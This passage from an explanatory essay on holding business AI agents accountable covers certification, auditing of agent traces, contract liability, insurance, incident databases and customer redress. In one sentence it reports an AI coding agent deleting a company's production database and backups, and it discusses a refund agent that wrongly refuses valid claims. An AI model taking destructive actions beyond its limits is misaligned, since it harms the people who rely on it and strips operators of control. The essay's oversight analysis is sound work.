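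No comparable investigator existed for business agents in late 2026, but companies could hire auditors. Accredited auditors can certify how a company manages its AI under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. Large vendors, including Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, have obtained certificates. The certificate covers policies and procedures, so it is weak evidence that a particular refund agent pays the right amount. AIUC-1, a private standard launched in 2025, is closer to what companies need because it applies to agents and includes technical tests.

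A certificate also describes the agent only as it was on the day of the test. Telukunta and colleagues cite work arguing that occasional audits can't be the only oversight of agents that choose their own steps. They also scored 35 public deployments on their own maturity scale, and all 35 fell in the lowest band. The scores are based on public information, so they may partly reflect how little companies disclose.

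For the retailer, the auditor's access matters more than the certificate. An auditor who receives a folder of traces from the refund team can only check what the team chose to include. If she instead draws 300 refunds at random from the payment system and finds a matching trace for each, she can be 95% confident that traces are missing for no more than about 1% of refunds. The auditor should report to the board's audit committee, because otherwise the head of customer service would be choosing her own auditor.

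### Contracts and insurance

Companies can agree by contract in advance who bears a loss, which is much easier than arguing about causes afterwards. But standard cloud contracts usually cap the vendor's liability at roughly a year's fees and exclude lost profits. If the retailer pays a platform vendor $24,000 a year and a fault in the platform causes $60,000 in wrong refunds, the retailer bears at least $36,000 even if the vendor accepts all the blame. Because the cap depends on fees, the vendor also has little financial reason to prevent a large loss to a small customer.

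Vendors have accepted wider liability when customers demanded it. Since 2023 Microsoft has promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot products. By late 2026, such promises were common for copyright but not for agents' mistakes. A small retailer probably can't negotiate a higher liability cap with Salesforce or Amazon. It may have more success with duties that are easy for the vendor to meet, such as giving notice of model changes and exporting logs within a few days of an incident. These duties don't compensate the retailer for a loss, but they give it evidence to use in a dispute.

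Insurance can cover losses that contracts leave out. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from faulty AI tools through the start-up Armilla. The company behind AIUC-1 links its certificate to insurance for agents. But some ordinary policies became narrower. From January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A company therefore can't assume that its existing policy covers its agents.

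Agents are hard to insure because many companies rent the same few models, so one fault can cause losses at many of them at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, and the chance of more than 20 in any year is below 1 in 500. If the losses all come from one faulty model update, there is a 99% chance of no claims in a given year and a 1% chance of claims totaling $100 million. The expected cost is $1 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital when the losses happen together.

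An insurer can also act as a forum. It can require logs before it pays, question the retailer about its controls, and raise the premium or withdraw cover. This gives the retailer a reason to keep good records, though only for losses that the policy covers. A payout of $20,000 for wrong refunds would not help shoppers whose valid claims the agent refused.

### Incident reports and redress

Public databases of AI incidents let companies learn from one another's failures, but most depend on press reports and volunteers. The AI Incident Database entry on PocketOS reproduces a news article. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor and states on each entry that the summary is AI-generated. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports significant data loss and is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced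 that Railway had recovered the data. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes the outages to poor review of AI-generated code and lists Amazon's cloud services among those affected, but Amazon denies both points.

These databases are useful for finding cases, but a company shouldn't treat an entry as a finding of fact. Compulsory reporting could bring in better evidence. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will require it from December 2027, but they won't cover a refund agent. Inside the retailer, employees may hide mistakes if a report leads straight to punishment. Software companies often use "blameless" reviews, which look for faults in the system and don't punish people for honest errors. These reviews still allow accountability, because the consequence can be a lower refund limit or a suspended agent. The retailer can reserve discipline for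 people who conceal errors or ignore a known danger.

Redress means putting things right for the people an agent has harmed. In late 2026, shoppers could already complain to the retailer, ask their card issuer to reverse a charge or go to a small claims court, as the Air Canada passenger did. All three routes depend on the shopper noticing the error and thinking it worth the trouble. If the refund agent wrongly refuses 1% of its 200 daily claims and one affected shopper in ten complains, then after 90 days it has wrongly refused 180 claims and the retailer has received 18 complaints. If the retailer pays only the people who complained, the other 162 remain out of pocket.

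A proper remedy would therefore start with the complaint and then use the traces to find similar cases. If the agent misread the returns policy for gifts, an employee can search for every gift return it has refused since it was last changed and pay those shoppers without waiting for them to complain. The employee who reviews a complaint must be able to overturn the agent's decision, and should read the shopper's message before the agent's summary of it. Agent 365 and Dataiku's product allow all this but don't do it automatically.

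### What oversight requires

| Premise | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| The system records every action | Traces from every platform, checked against payment records, and a note when an employee acts on an agent's advice |
| The record shows what caused the outcome | A written agreement, made before launch, on which team or vendor has to prevent which failure |
| Every agent has a named owner | An owner for each whole process as well as for each agent |
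| The owner could have prevented the outcome | Controls that the owner has tested, and the right to refuse the role without them |
| Someone independent can demand the record | An auditor with direct access to logs and payment data, who doesn't report to the owner |
| Consequences can follow | Power to restrict or suspend the agent, contract terms and insurance that cover its errors, and repayment of every customer affected |
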